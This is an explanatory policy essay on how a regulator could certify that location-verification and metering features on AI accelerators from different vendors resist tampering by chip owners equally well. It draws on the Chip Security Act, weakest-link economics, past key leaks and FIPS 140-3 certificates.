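# Certifying that governance features on AI chips from different vendors resist attack equally well

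## What a regulator would have to compare

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models far faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia and AMD sell data-centre accelerators as graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own, the TPU. Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators. Governments that want some control over AI development have turned to these chips because only a few companies can design them and because chips are easier to count than software or people.

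A governance feature is a function on or around an accelerator that lets an outside party check or limit its use. Location verification checks whether a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is, and a government could use it to catch smuggling. Metering records how much computation a chip has done, or what kind, in a form the owner cannot falsify. A government could use it to check, for example, a company's declaration of how much computation went into a model.

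Rules on governance features for AI chips would cover several vendors, each of which would build the feature in its own way. Assurance is justified confidence that a feature works as claimed against a stated attacker. The regulator would need equivalent assurance, which is evidence that different vendors' features meet the same minimum resistance to the same attacker.

Location verification is ahead of metering in Congress because of smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows the real figure, because the estimates are based on the smuggling that investigators have detected.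 Chips are easy to divert because they may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user, and they can be diverted at each sale.

### One location check, part by part

A popular proposal is delay-based, or ping-based, location verification. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a signal. The chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the landmark times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip can't be far away.

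If the round trip takes a time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so no reply from Shenzhen could reach a landmark in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. The chip is usually much nearer than the limit, because signals in real cables travel more slowly and less directly than a beam of light, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer, provided that the reply really came from that chip.

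Most of the security depends on that condition, which in turn depends on the device key and the firmware. The device key is a secret number that the manufacturer places in each chip. The chip signs messages with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The firmware is the low-level software that runs the chip and controls what the device key signs. When the chip powers on, a process called secure boot uses a small piece of permanent code to check that the vendor has signed the firmware, and halts if the signature is wrong.

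The landmark's request contains a fresh random number so that the owner cannot replay an old reply. The firmware combines this number with the chip's identity and the firmware version, then signs the statement with the device key to produce an attestation. An accelerator usually has no internet connection of its own, so every message goes through its host server, an ordinary computer that also belongs to the owner. The host can delay or drop messages but cannot forge them without the device key. The verifier, which may be the vendor, the exporter or a government agency, checks the signature against the vendor's list of genuine chips, checks the firmware version and converts the delay into a distance.

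If one part fails, the others do not help much, even if they are sound. Somebody with a copy of the device key could load it onto a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would return prompt and valid replies while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The verifier would measure the timing correctly but wrongly conclude that the chip was in or near Kuala Lumpur. Broken secure boot has a similar effect, because altered firmware could misuse the key without anyone extracting it. Anyone who holds the vendor's signing key can also make any firmware pass. Finally, the verifier cannot distinguish a smuggled chip that never replies from a lawfully held chip that someone has switched off.

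Metering would rely on the same key, boot process and firmware, but the count of operations would come from the chip itself. A verifier who doubted the count would have no independent physical measurement to check it against, like the delay that the landmark measures from outside the chip. A regulator therefore has even more reason to ask how well each vendor protects the firmware.

### When the owner is the attacker

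A governance feature has to resist attack by the chip's owner, or by whoever has the chip after it is resold, whereas most computer security features protect the owner from somebody else. Most buyers will never try to defeat the feature, but the regulator cannot tell in advance which ones will.

Unlike an ordinary hacker, this attacker owns the chip, controls the building, power supply, host server and network, and can work on the chip for years without alerting anyone. The vendor can fix a firmware flaw only if the owner allows the update, and cannot fix a flaw in the silicon at all. A feature that a laboratory approves in 2027 may have to resist attacks made with 2032 equipment.

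An owner with many chips also has an advantage. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at once. Someone with 10,000 chips can ruin 50 in experiments and lose only 0.5% of them. If an attack that works on the rest costs a hypothetical $5 million to develop, that is about $500 a chip. If a government wants the chips, the owner may also have access to a state's laboratories and budget.

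Any claim about resistance has to specify the attacker. One vendor may have designed its feature to resist a reseller with a soldering iron, and another to resist a national laboratory. Both could truthfully call their features tamper-resistant, but the regulator couldn't tell from that whether the two are equally resistant.

### The Chip Security Act

As of 8 December 2026, location verification was still a proposal before Congress. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version of the bill in May 2025. That text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also ordered a study of "workload verification methods", the closest the legislation has come to metering. A proposed rewrite from July 2025, U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), moved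 the deadline to one year and added a list of acceptable methods that later versions kept.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would require ten more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, and cost $12 million through 2031. Those staff would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but their tasks do not include testing chips.

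The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered the text as an amendment in June. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version. On 8 December a senior House Republican released a new text of more than 4,000 pages. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that this text contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. The article does not name the Chip Security Act, and negotiators may have changed the act's wording since the summer.

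Huizenga's amendment, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), directs the Secretary of Commerce to require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" on covered data-centre chips that go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, using techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. Ping-based checks qualify, as do other methods.

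| Method the amendment allows | Where the evidence comes from | What an evader would have to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | An inspector who counts the chips | The inspector's timing, access or honesty |
| Attestations by companies | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another approved entity | The company's records, physical control or honesty |
| Ping-based location verification | A timed reply to a trusted landmark server | The device key, secure boot or firmware |
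| Other mechanisms or combinations | Whatever gives the Secretary "significant confidence" | Depends on the mechanism |

In the amendment, "attestation" means a company's statement that it can account for its chips, not a cryptographic proof. One exporter might then comply through paperwork and another through cryptographically signed replies. To show that the two are equally hard to cheat, a regulator would have to compare the risk that a manager lies with the risk that a key is stolen. Inspections also have weaknesses. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, observes that the committee's text asks for "periodic" audits but does not make them random, so an owner with enough notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but this point does not depend on legal expertise.

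The amendment contains no test of resistance to attack. It does not define an attacker, set a pass mark or give any laboratory a role. It mentions tampering in two places. The final rule "may include" a duty to report chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm, including cases with evidence of tampering. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, required the rule to include that duty. Two years after enactment, and then annually for three years, the Secretary must also study how susceptible various protective methods are to tampering and what it would cost to circumvent them at scale.

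That cost estimate is the most useful part of the text for comparing vendors, because a regulator can compare different designs by how much it costs to defeat their features. But the estimate would arrive a year after the first requirements took effect, and it would cover methods in general, with no duty to examine each vendor's product. A poor result would not by itself bar a chip from export. The Secretary could require better mechanisms in response but would not have to.

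Two further clauses work against a common standard. One lets the Secretary require mechanisms that differ by region and by party. The other says that the amendment does not direct the Secretary to mandate any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, so a vendor whose current chips protect the device key poorly may not have to redesign them.

### The argument over feasibility

Public debate has mostly been about whether companies can build the feature at all. In July 2025 industry bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked the House committee for a review of technical feasibility and standardisation before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

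Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, describes Nvidia's own view differently. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

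A sponsor's memory of private talks is thin evidence on its own, but other facts point the same way. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors, and researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that the scheme would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It seems safe to conclude that Nvidia could implement the scheme, but this evidence doesn't show what AMD or Google could build on the chips they sell or use today.

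The association's word "untested" is harder to dismiss than "infeasible", because a determined owner can still defeat a feature that is cheap and easy to add. A feature can also do harm. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location functions would open new weaknesses in the systems that use the chips. Whether that happens depends on how well each vendor builds the function, so a regulator would have to assess that too.

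### Three questions and the people who answer them

Much of this dispute runs together three questions that need different evidence.

A regulator can establish whether the feature exists by reading the vendor's documents or examining the chip. Foster's account is relevant only to this question.

A regulator would have to compare whether each feature works when the chip's owner cooperates. In a location check, a chip in Malaysia should pass and a chip in Shenzhen should fail, and the results should stay the same across networks and firmware versions. The H100 demonstration is evidence of this kind. A tester can write the test cases beforehand and run the same ones on every vendor's product.

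The regulator would also have to ask whether each feature resists attack. No list of test cases can settle this, because an attacker can try something that isn't on the list. A failed attack shows only that a particular team, with the time and equipment it had, did not succeed. Two vendors' features may do equally well on the first two questions but differ widely in how well they resist attack. CSET's researchers made security one of their four criteria for location methods, and Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four.

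Regulators seldom evaluate a product's resistance to attack themselves. In other industries, they rely on certification. The vendor applies for a certificate. An evaluation laboratory, an accredited company that the vendor usually pays, examines the product and in some schemes attacks it. A certification body, often part of a government, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. The regulator writes the rule that gives the certificate legal force. For AI chips, the regulator would most likely be the Bureau of Industry and Security. The regulator often sees only the certificate and a public summary, while the detailed findings stay with the vendor, the laboratory and the certification body.

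A certificate covers the exact hardware, firmware and configuration the laboratory examined, called the target of evaluation. If the vendor later changes the firmware, the certificate still describes the old version. To make products comparable, a scheme may use a protection profile, a document that sets security requirements for a product type regardless of vendor. Protection profiles are part of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. Evaluators can also rate an attack by its attack potential, a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment it needs.

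A regulator with certificates from two vendors would have to check what each one covers. The certificates may look alike even if one laboratory examined only the device key and the other examined the whole chain from secure boot to the signed reply. The regulator would also have to check the certificates that some chips already hold for their cryptographic functions, because laboratories issued those for other purposes and assumed different attackers.

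## Why the easiest vendor to defeat limits the whole scheme

A smuggler who wants computing power needs to defeat only one vendor's governance feature, as long as that vendor's chips are available and good enough for the work. If a regulator approves five vendors and a competent engineer can defeat one vendor's feature in a week, the smuggler does not need to defeat the other four. The regulator therefore needs to know how the weakest feature compares with the rest.

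### The economics of the weakest link

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it, and the usual worry is that too few will help. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the size of this problem depends on how individual contributions combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies this to computer systems and illustrates it with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined labour, total effort counts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over the lowest stretch, only the smallest effort counts, which is the weakest-link case. If a city has several walls and only the highest matters, the largest effort counts, which is the best-shot case.

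In Varian's model each party chooses an effort *x*, pays *c* for each unit of it and gains *v* if the system works. With two parties and a weakest link, the first party's expected payoff is

*P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂)) · *v*₁ − *c*₁*x*₁

where *P* is the probability that the system works. Once the first party has matched the second, further effort costs money and leaves the minimum unchanged, so it stops there. Any equal level of effort, from zero up to a ceiling, is therefore stable. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost (*v*/*c*) sets the ceiling.

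Varian also shows that when effort is more burdensome for some parties than others, reliability falls as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very burdensome. The same applies to a list of approved vendors. If each vendor independently has a 10% chance of shipping a feature that is easy to defeat, the chance that at least one does so is 41% with five vendors and 65% with ten.

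People handle weakest-link problems fairly well in the laboratory. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. That makes sense if people who contribute too little are also harmed by the resulting failure. Chip vendors mostly aren't harmed in this way. A vendor has still made a sale when its chip is smuggled, so it may lose little when its feature fails, apart from its reputation and any legal penalty. In the model's terms, *v* could be close to zero.

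Making vendors pay for every failure, however careful they were, would be strict liability, which Varian finds does not generally work when security depends on the weakest link. A party that expects full compensation for any failure has no reason to make an effort itself, and its lack of effort lowers the minimum. A standard of due care, under which a party pays only if it fell below the standard, does work. For chips, the standard would be a minimum level of resistance for every vendor, and somebody would have to be able to observe whether a vendor met it.

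### A smuggler's choice between two vendors

A smuggler also cares about price and speed, which have no counterpart in the story of the walls. Suppose a smuggler buys *N* chips at a price *p* each. Defeating the governance feature takes a fixed cost *F* to develop the attack and a further cost *a* to apply it to each chip. Each chip delivers performance *s*, relative to some reference chip. A unit of performance then costs

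(*p* + *a* + *F*/*N*) / *s*

and the smuggler picks the vendor for which this figure is lowest.

Suppose Vendor A charges $30,000 for a chip with performance 1.0, and defeating its governance feature costs $5 million plus $200 per chip. Vendor B charges $20,000 for a chip with performance 0.8, and defeating its feature costs $100,000 plus $50 per chip. If a smuggler buys 10,000 chips, the fixed cost adds $500 per chip from A and $10 per chip from B. Each unit of performance then costs $30,700 from A and $25,075 from B ($20,060 divided by 0.8). The smuggler buys from B, so A's better security makes no difference.

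Now suppose the regulator makes B match A, so that an attack on B also costs $5 million plus $200 per chip. B's figure rises only to $25,875. The smuggler pays about 3% more and still buys from B, even though the fixed cost has gone up fifty-fold. Smaller buyers feel the change much more:

| Chips bought | Vendor A, cost per unit of performance | Vendor B | Vendor B with A's attack costs |
|---|---|---|---|
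| 100 | $80,200 | $26,313 | $87,750 |
| 1,000 | $35,200 | $25,188 | $31,500 |
| 10,000 | $30,700 | $25,075 | $25,875 |

Once B has matched A, the buyer of 100 chips must pay at least $80,200 per unit, about three times as much as before. A high fixed cost can therefore deter a small reseller, at least until someone who has already developed the attack offers to sell it, but does little to deter an organisation buying at scale.

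The cost per chip does not shrink in this way. Given A's fixed cost, B's attack cost per chip would have to rise from $200 to $4,060 before a buyer of 10,000 chips preferred A. If only B's fixed cost changed, it would have to reach $43.6 million. Detection also raises the smuggler's costs. If inspectors or the vendor find and disable a share *q* of the smuggled chips, the cost per working chip is multiplied by 1/(1 − *q*). Losing about 16% of B's chips would have the same effect as raising B's attack cost to $4,060 per chip, before counting fines, prison or the loss of a supplier.

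Some proposed designs try to make each chip laborious to attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that stealing data might take only one compromised device, whereas evading a licensing rule might mean modifying thousands or millions of accelerators. The success rate, the available equipment and the time per modification would then limit the attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) assumes a clandestine project with $1 billion to spend. It proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker altering the silicon would need thousands of high-precision edits per chip.

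That helps only if the attacker has to alter the silicon. An attacker may need to discover a firmware flaw only once, and can then exploit it on each further chip with almost no extra effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that for some classes of attacker, the realistic vulnerabilities are mostly logical flaws of this kind, such as weak secure boot.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats key extraction as the main security issue for location checks that rely on the chip. A smuggler has to extract a key from every chip if each has its own, but only one key per batch if all the chips in a batch share it.

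### Leaked keys and forged certificates

Android phones have had the batch problem with their attestation keys, which let a banking app, for example, check that a phone's software is unmodified. Many phones share each key, because a unique key would let apps track individual users. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* reports that some manufacturers failed to protect these keys. Anyone who obtains an unprotected key can load it onto a different device, which then passes the check.

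Keys can leak because test tools let a manufacturer load them from an unencrypted file, and some manufacturers or suppliers have used such files outside testing. Google's certification rules forbid this on phones for sale, but fully automated checks are impractical, so Google relies partly on audits and the manufacturers' own statements. A service that accepts every certified phone is therefore exposed to the mistakes of the least careful manufacturer.

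A-SIT Plus, which sells software for checking attestations, thinks the leaks do little harm in most uses, because criminals who want to rob phone users have cheaper methods. The leaks instead benefit people who control a device and want it to pass a check it should fail. An accelerator's owner would be in that position.

Google publishes a list of revoked keys. Community reports, which A-SIT Plus treats as anecdotal, suggest that traded keys often last a few days to a couple of weeks once many people use them. A key used sparingly might last longer. Revoking a key also makes legitimate phones from the same batch fail attestation, which is one reason Android has moved to short-lived certificates that phones obtain online. Accelerators could avoid this problem, since a regulator wants to identify each chip and has no reason to let batches share keys.

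GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*, from the developers of a security-focused version of Android, describes another remedy, called pinning. An app ties itself to one phone's key, so its security depends on that phone instead of on all manufacturers. An exporter could similarly register each accelerator's key before shipment. Stealing another vendor's key would then gain an attacker nothing, although an owner could still try to extract the registered key, as researchers have done with attestation keys in servers. GrapheneOS also reports that some low-quality phones shipped with broken attestation even though their certification required it to work.

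Copy protection for films had a similar weakness. AACS, the encryption system on HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs, relied on secret keys inside every licensed player. *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (Princeton CITP, 2007) reports that by April 2007, analysts had extracted enough keys from software players to decrypt every disc sold until then. The authority behind AACS could blacklist a compromised player's keys on new discs, but this would stop honest customers' players from working, so it first had the software reissued.

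The blacklist took effect in May, about three months after the first player key appeared online. The delay was partly due to a licensing agreement that gave manufacturers ninety days' notice. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) reports that the company SlySoft could copy the new discs before their official release date. SlySoft had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted the others, so the blacklist only moved the attack to another player.

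The weakest link matters even more for films than for chips, because one decrypted film can be copied any number of times, whereas compromising an accelerator yields only that accelerator. Not every leak can be traced to a careless manufacturer. When certificates for the hardware-protected tier of Microsoft's PlayReady system leaked, Red Hot Cyber reported that the original source was unknown. The leak shows that secrets also escape from systems with stronger protection, but because its source is unknown, it isn't evidence that the easiest vendor to defeat limits the whole scheme.

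Web security has the purest example of a weakest link. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and any authority that a browser trusts can vouch for any site. In 2011 an attacker hacked DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates, including some for Google's sites. DigiNotar had passed its periodic audits. Websites that had bought their certificates from more careful authorities were no safer, because browsers accepted DigiNotar's certificates as well.

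The industry responded with public logs of certificates, which make false ones easier to find but do not stop anyone issuing them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a recent case in which an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse, but it had missed the log entries until outsiders noticed them. Exposure also depended on the verifier, because Microsoft trusted Fina by default while Apple, Mozilla, Android and Chrome did not. A regulator can likewise refuse to trust a vendor whose feature it cannot assess.

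Chips are less vulnerable than web certificates in that defeating vendor B's feature does not also defeat vendor A's, unless the two share a component or a signing key. If every vendor used the same design, their features would resist attack equally well, but one flaw could expose them all. A requirement for equivalent assurance should therefore leave vendors free to build the feature differently.

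### Where the model breaks down

The calculation for vendors A and B assumes that the smuggler can buy as many of either chip as it likes, but advanced accelerators are often scarce. If only 1,000 of B's chips reach the grey market, a smuggler who needs 10,000 chips has to buy A's chips for the rest and pay for both attacks, so A's security matters again.

Software can also tie a buyer to one vendor, because programs written and tuned for one company's chips may need a lot of work before they run well on another's. In the order for 10,000 chips, choosing B saves the smuggler roughly $45 million, so the smuggler would stay with A if converting the software cost more than that. But conversion is a fixed cost, so it would matter less in an order for 100,000 chips.

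The formula accounts for speed by treating five of B's chips as a perfect substitute for four of A's, but each extra chip also needs electricity, cooling and a place in a server. If these cost $22,500 per chip, B's advantage disappears. A chip with too little memory or slow connections to other chips might be useless for training a large model, however cheap it is. These requirements may loosen over time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that better methods of decentralised training could let attackers coordinate large training runs over slower links.

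The regulator's main concern is the weakest governance feature among the chips that a smuggler could buy in quantity and put to serious use. An obscure, slow chip with poor key protection may not matter much. But the regulator would have to review which chips matter as prices, supply and software changed.

### What "equivalent" could mean

Two vendors' features can be equivalent in at least three senses, and a vendor will prefer the one it can satisfy most cheaply.

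*Same requirements* means that both vendors had to meet the same written rules. A regulator can check this from documents, but the rules may leave room for good and bad implementations. Every Android phone with broken attestation was supposed to meet the same requirement as the phones where it worked.

Two features have the *same measured resistance* if attackers with the same skill, equipment and access need about the same effort to defeat either one. Evaluators might express that effort in money or in attack-potential points. Because the effort depends on the attacker, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for dividing attackers into tiers instead of classifying a device as tamper-proof or not.

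*Same remaining risk* means that, with all the protections in place, each vendor's chips are likely to be used for the same amount of illicit computing. This is what the regulator ultimately cares about, and equal resistance does not ensure it. When B's attack costs exactly matched A's, B was still $4,825 cheaper per unit of performance. To make B no more attractive than A, the regulator would have to demand far more resistance from B.

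Such a rule would be hard to run. Prices and supply can change in weeks, while a certificate might stay in force for years, and B could fairly complain that it was being penalised for selling cheaply. It seems more workable to certify a minimum resistance against a stated attacker and manage the remaining risk in other ways, such as more frequent inspections of chips that smugglers favour. The regulator should still distinguish resistance from export risk, because a certificate of equal resistance doesn't establish that two chips are equally safe to export.

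### What can be learned from failed attacks

If a laboratory tries the same attack many times on each vendor's chip and finds no significant difference in how often it succeeds, that is weak evidence that the chips are equally resistant. An ordinary significance test assumes that the success rates are equal and checks for evidence against this, which a small or careless experiment usually won't produce.

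Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is about as good as an established one. They use a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. The tester first fixes a margin Δ, the largest tolerable shortfall. If the attack succeeds at a rate *p*_A on vendor A's chip and *p*_B on vendor B's, the tester starts by assuming that *p*_B − *p*_A is at least Δ. B passes only if the upper confidence limit for the difference is below Δ.

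Say the margin is five percentage points, and the attack succeeds in 10 of 200 attempts on A and 14 of 200 on B. An ordinary test finds no significant difference between these rates of 5% and 7%. But the upper 95% limit for the gap is about 5.9 points, so B fails the non-inferiority test. With 2,000 attempts on each chip and the same rates, the limit drops to about 3.2 points and B passes. An ordinary test would now show that B is worse, which is consistent with B passing because the gap is smaller than the margin.

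Choosing the margin is a policy decision. If each attempt stands for one chip, a five-point margin allows up to 500 more successful evasions among 10,000 chips. The test only compares B with A, so B can pass by being as bad as A. A regulator would also need to set an absolute minimum for resistance.

Often none of the laboratory's attempts will succeed. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each independent attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 failures in a row, this upper limit on the success rate is nearly 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row.

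Even a 1% success rate per attempt can be too high. If the owner can repeat the attack on the same chip without damaging it or alerting anyone, the chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 63%. A useful test would therefore record the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker, including whether it destroys the chip.

The bigger problem is that both methods assume the trials are a fair sample of future attempts. Unlike a disease, an attacker learns from each failure, tries something else, and can use a method that works on every chip with the same flaw. The success rate might be practically zero for two years and practically 100% the week after. Three hundred failures by one team with one method may provide little more evidence than a single trial, and testing 300 chips of the same design does not help if they all share the flaw.

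AACS is a good example. Customers who got the updated discs early found that none of the previously leaked keys worked on them. But SlySoft had another key, which no amount of testing with the old ones would have revealed.

Non-inferiority tests and the 3/*n* rule are still useful for a fixed attack that the tester has described in advance, as long as nobody applies the result to other attacks. They are better justified when the variation is random, as with network delays, false alarms and small differences between chips from the same production line.

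## Conformance testing: FIPS 140 and the certificates chips already hold

In conformance testing, a laboratory checks a product against written requirements, using test cases it knows in advance. A regulator would probably start with conformance testing, because one leading AI accelerator and many server processors already hold certificates of this kind.

The certificates come from FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are the parts of a product that encrypt data, make signatures and hold the keys. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data have to use validated modules, which gives chip vendors a commercial reason to seek validation. The standard matters for location verification because a chip's signed reply is only as trustworthy as the module that signs it. But agencies buy validated modules to protect their own data, whereas a location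 check needs the module to keep a secret from the chip's owner.

### How a module gets its certificate

The vendor first draws a boundary around the module, and the requirements apply to what is inside it. The module may be a whole appliance, a single chip or a small part of a chip. For a server processor code-named Turin, AMD (2025) drew the boundary mainly around a small Arm processor, a cryptographic coprocessor, a hardware random number generator and some one-time fuses. The rest of the processor, including the cores that run the customer's software, is outside. AMD explains this in the module's security policy, a public document describing the module and the rules for using it. The company that tested the module, atsec, also prepared this document.

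The algorithm tests come next. A test system run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sends inputs to the module and compares the module's outputs with the correct answers. NIST's *Certificate #5085* (2025) has 37 algorithm entries for Turin, including several for ECDSA, a common signature method. These tests are likely to detect arithmetic errors, but a module that leaks its key can easily pass them because its outputs are still correct.

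An accredited laboratory then checks the other requirements, for example that the module tests itself at start-up, stops after an error and erases keys on command. It sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with Canada's Communications Security Establishment. The programme's reviewers judge the report and issue the certificate, but do not normally repeat the tests. They know little about the product before the report arrives, and NIST describes its public list of modules under test as a marketing service for vendors.

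The standard has four levels. They differ in many ways, but the physical requirements matter most when the attacker owns the chip:

| Level | Physical protection for a single chip | Who may operate the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade packaging | Anyone |
| 2 | An opaque coating or package that shows signs of tampering | Someone who proves they hold a permitted role |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong enclosure, and testing or protection against extreme temperatures and voltages | Someone who proves their identity |
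| 4 | A coating that is likely to ruin the chip if anyone removes it, and active protection against extreme conditions and induced faults | Someone who proves their identity in more than one way |

Larger modules, such as the boxes banks use to store keys, must also erase their keys when someone opens a cover (level 3) or breaks through the casing from any direction (level 4).

The step from level 1 to level 2, which adds tamper evidence, does little against a smuggler. Tamper evidence works when the attacker has to return the device to someone who will examine it. A smuggler who owns the chip can cut it open and throw it away, and the marks matter only if an inspector later asks to see that particular chip. Levels 3 and 4 make it harder for the owner to tamper with the chip even if nobody inspects it.

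### Which accelerators have been through it

NIST's active list has 771 certificates, the latest from 26 November 2026. Only one names a data-centre AI accelerator, Nvidia's H100. The chip received certificate 5446 on 28 July 2026, about four years after Nvidia announced it. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from 2025 had already included the H100 among the modules under test. Blackwell, the next generation, is not on NIST's active list.

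Nvidia's only other entry is for Vera, a server processor rather than an accelerator. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module* (2026), the module was under review for much of the autumn and received certificate 5600 on 23 November.

The list does not name AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium or Intel's Gaudi. All four companies hold certificates for other products, some with names that are easy to misread. Google's "Tensor" entries, for instance, are for phone chips, not the Tensor Processing Unit. AMD's entries cover a networking product and the security processors in its server, desktop and laptop chips. AMD's own summary of its validated products does not mention Instinct either.

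Four entries on the active list have no vendor or product name, so one of them could in principle be an accelerator. Another 226 modules were at laboratories on 28 November. NIST names 225 of them, and none is a data-centre AI accelerator. AMD's only entry is Versal, a programmable chip. A product could also be between the two lists, awaiting review, as Vera was.

If the Commerce Department made a FIPS certificate a condition of export now, the H100 would be the only accelerator known to qualify. Other vendors' chips might be just as secure or more secure, but nobody could tell from the lists, because a missing certificate may only mean that the vendor never applied.

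### Nvidia's certificate beside AMD's

Three certificates show how hard it is to compare even validated products. The H100's level comes from *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy Nvidia hired to help with validation. The details for AMD's older Genoa processors come from NIST's *Certificate #4941* (2025).

| Certificate | Product | Module type | Overall level | Date |
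|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5446 | Nvidia H100, an accelerator | Hardware | 2 | 28 July 2026 |
| 4941 | AMD Genoa, a family of server processors | Firmware-hybrid | 1 | 15 January 2025 |
| 5085 | AMD Turin, a server processor | Hardware | 1 | 22 October 2025 |

The table provides no evidence about how an Nvidia accelerator compares with an AMD accelerator. Nvidia appears to be one level ahead, but the H100 is an accelerator and the AMD products are general-purpose processors, which do a different job. The two could even be in the same server, since *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists AMD processors among the hosts that support Nvidia's security features.

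The overall level also leaves out a lot, because it is the lowest level that the module reached in any applicable area. Turin reached level 3 for firmware security and level 2 for life-cycle assurance, which includes how the vendor develops and delivers the module. Its overall level is 1 because it reached only level 1 in physical security and most other areas. The H100 must have reached at least level 2 in every applicable area, but its overall level does not show where it did better. A regulator worried mainly about altered firmware might reasonably prefer a chip with level 3 for firmware and level 1 for everything else to a chip with level 2 throughout.

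AMD's two certificates are not directly comparable either. Both cover the cryptographic coprocessor in AMD's secure processor, but Genoa's is for a "firmware-hybrid" module and Turin's is for a hardware module. The laboratory's tested configurations include seven processor models for Genoa and only one for Turin, the EPYC 9B45, with one hardware version and one firmware version. A regulator who compared the two certificates would find that Turin reached higher levels in two areas, but would not know how much of the difference comes from the silicon and how much from what AMD chose to submit.

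The most serious difficulty is that a governance feature may rely on parts that are outside the validated module's boundary or that use functions the validation does not approve. AMD's security policy for Turin lists several such functions, including one that hashes the contents of memory for a platform configuration register, which normally records the software a machine has loaded. The function is not approved because it uses a standard hash function with a non-standard starting value. This does not make it insecure, but an attestation that used it would depend on a function that the FIPS certificate does not support, even though the function runs on a validated module.

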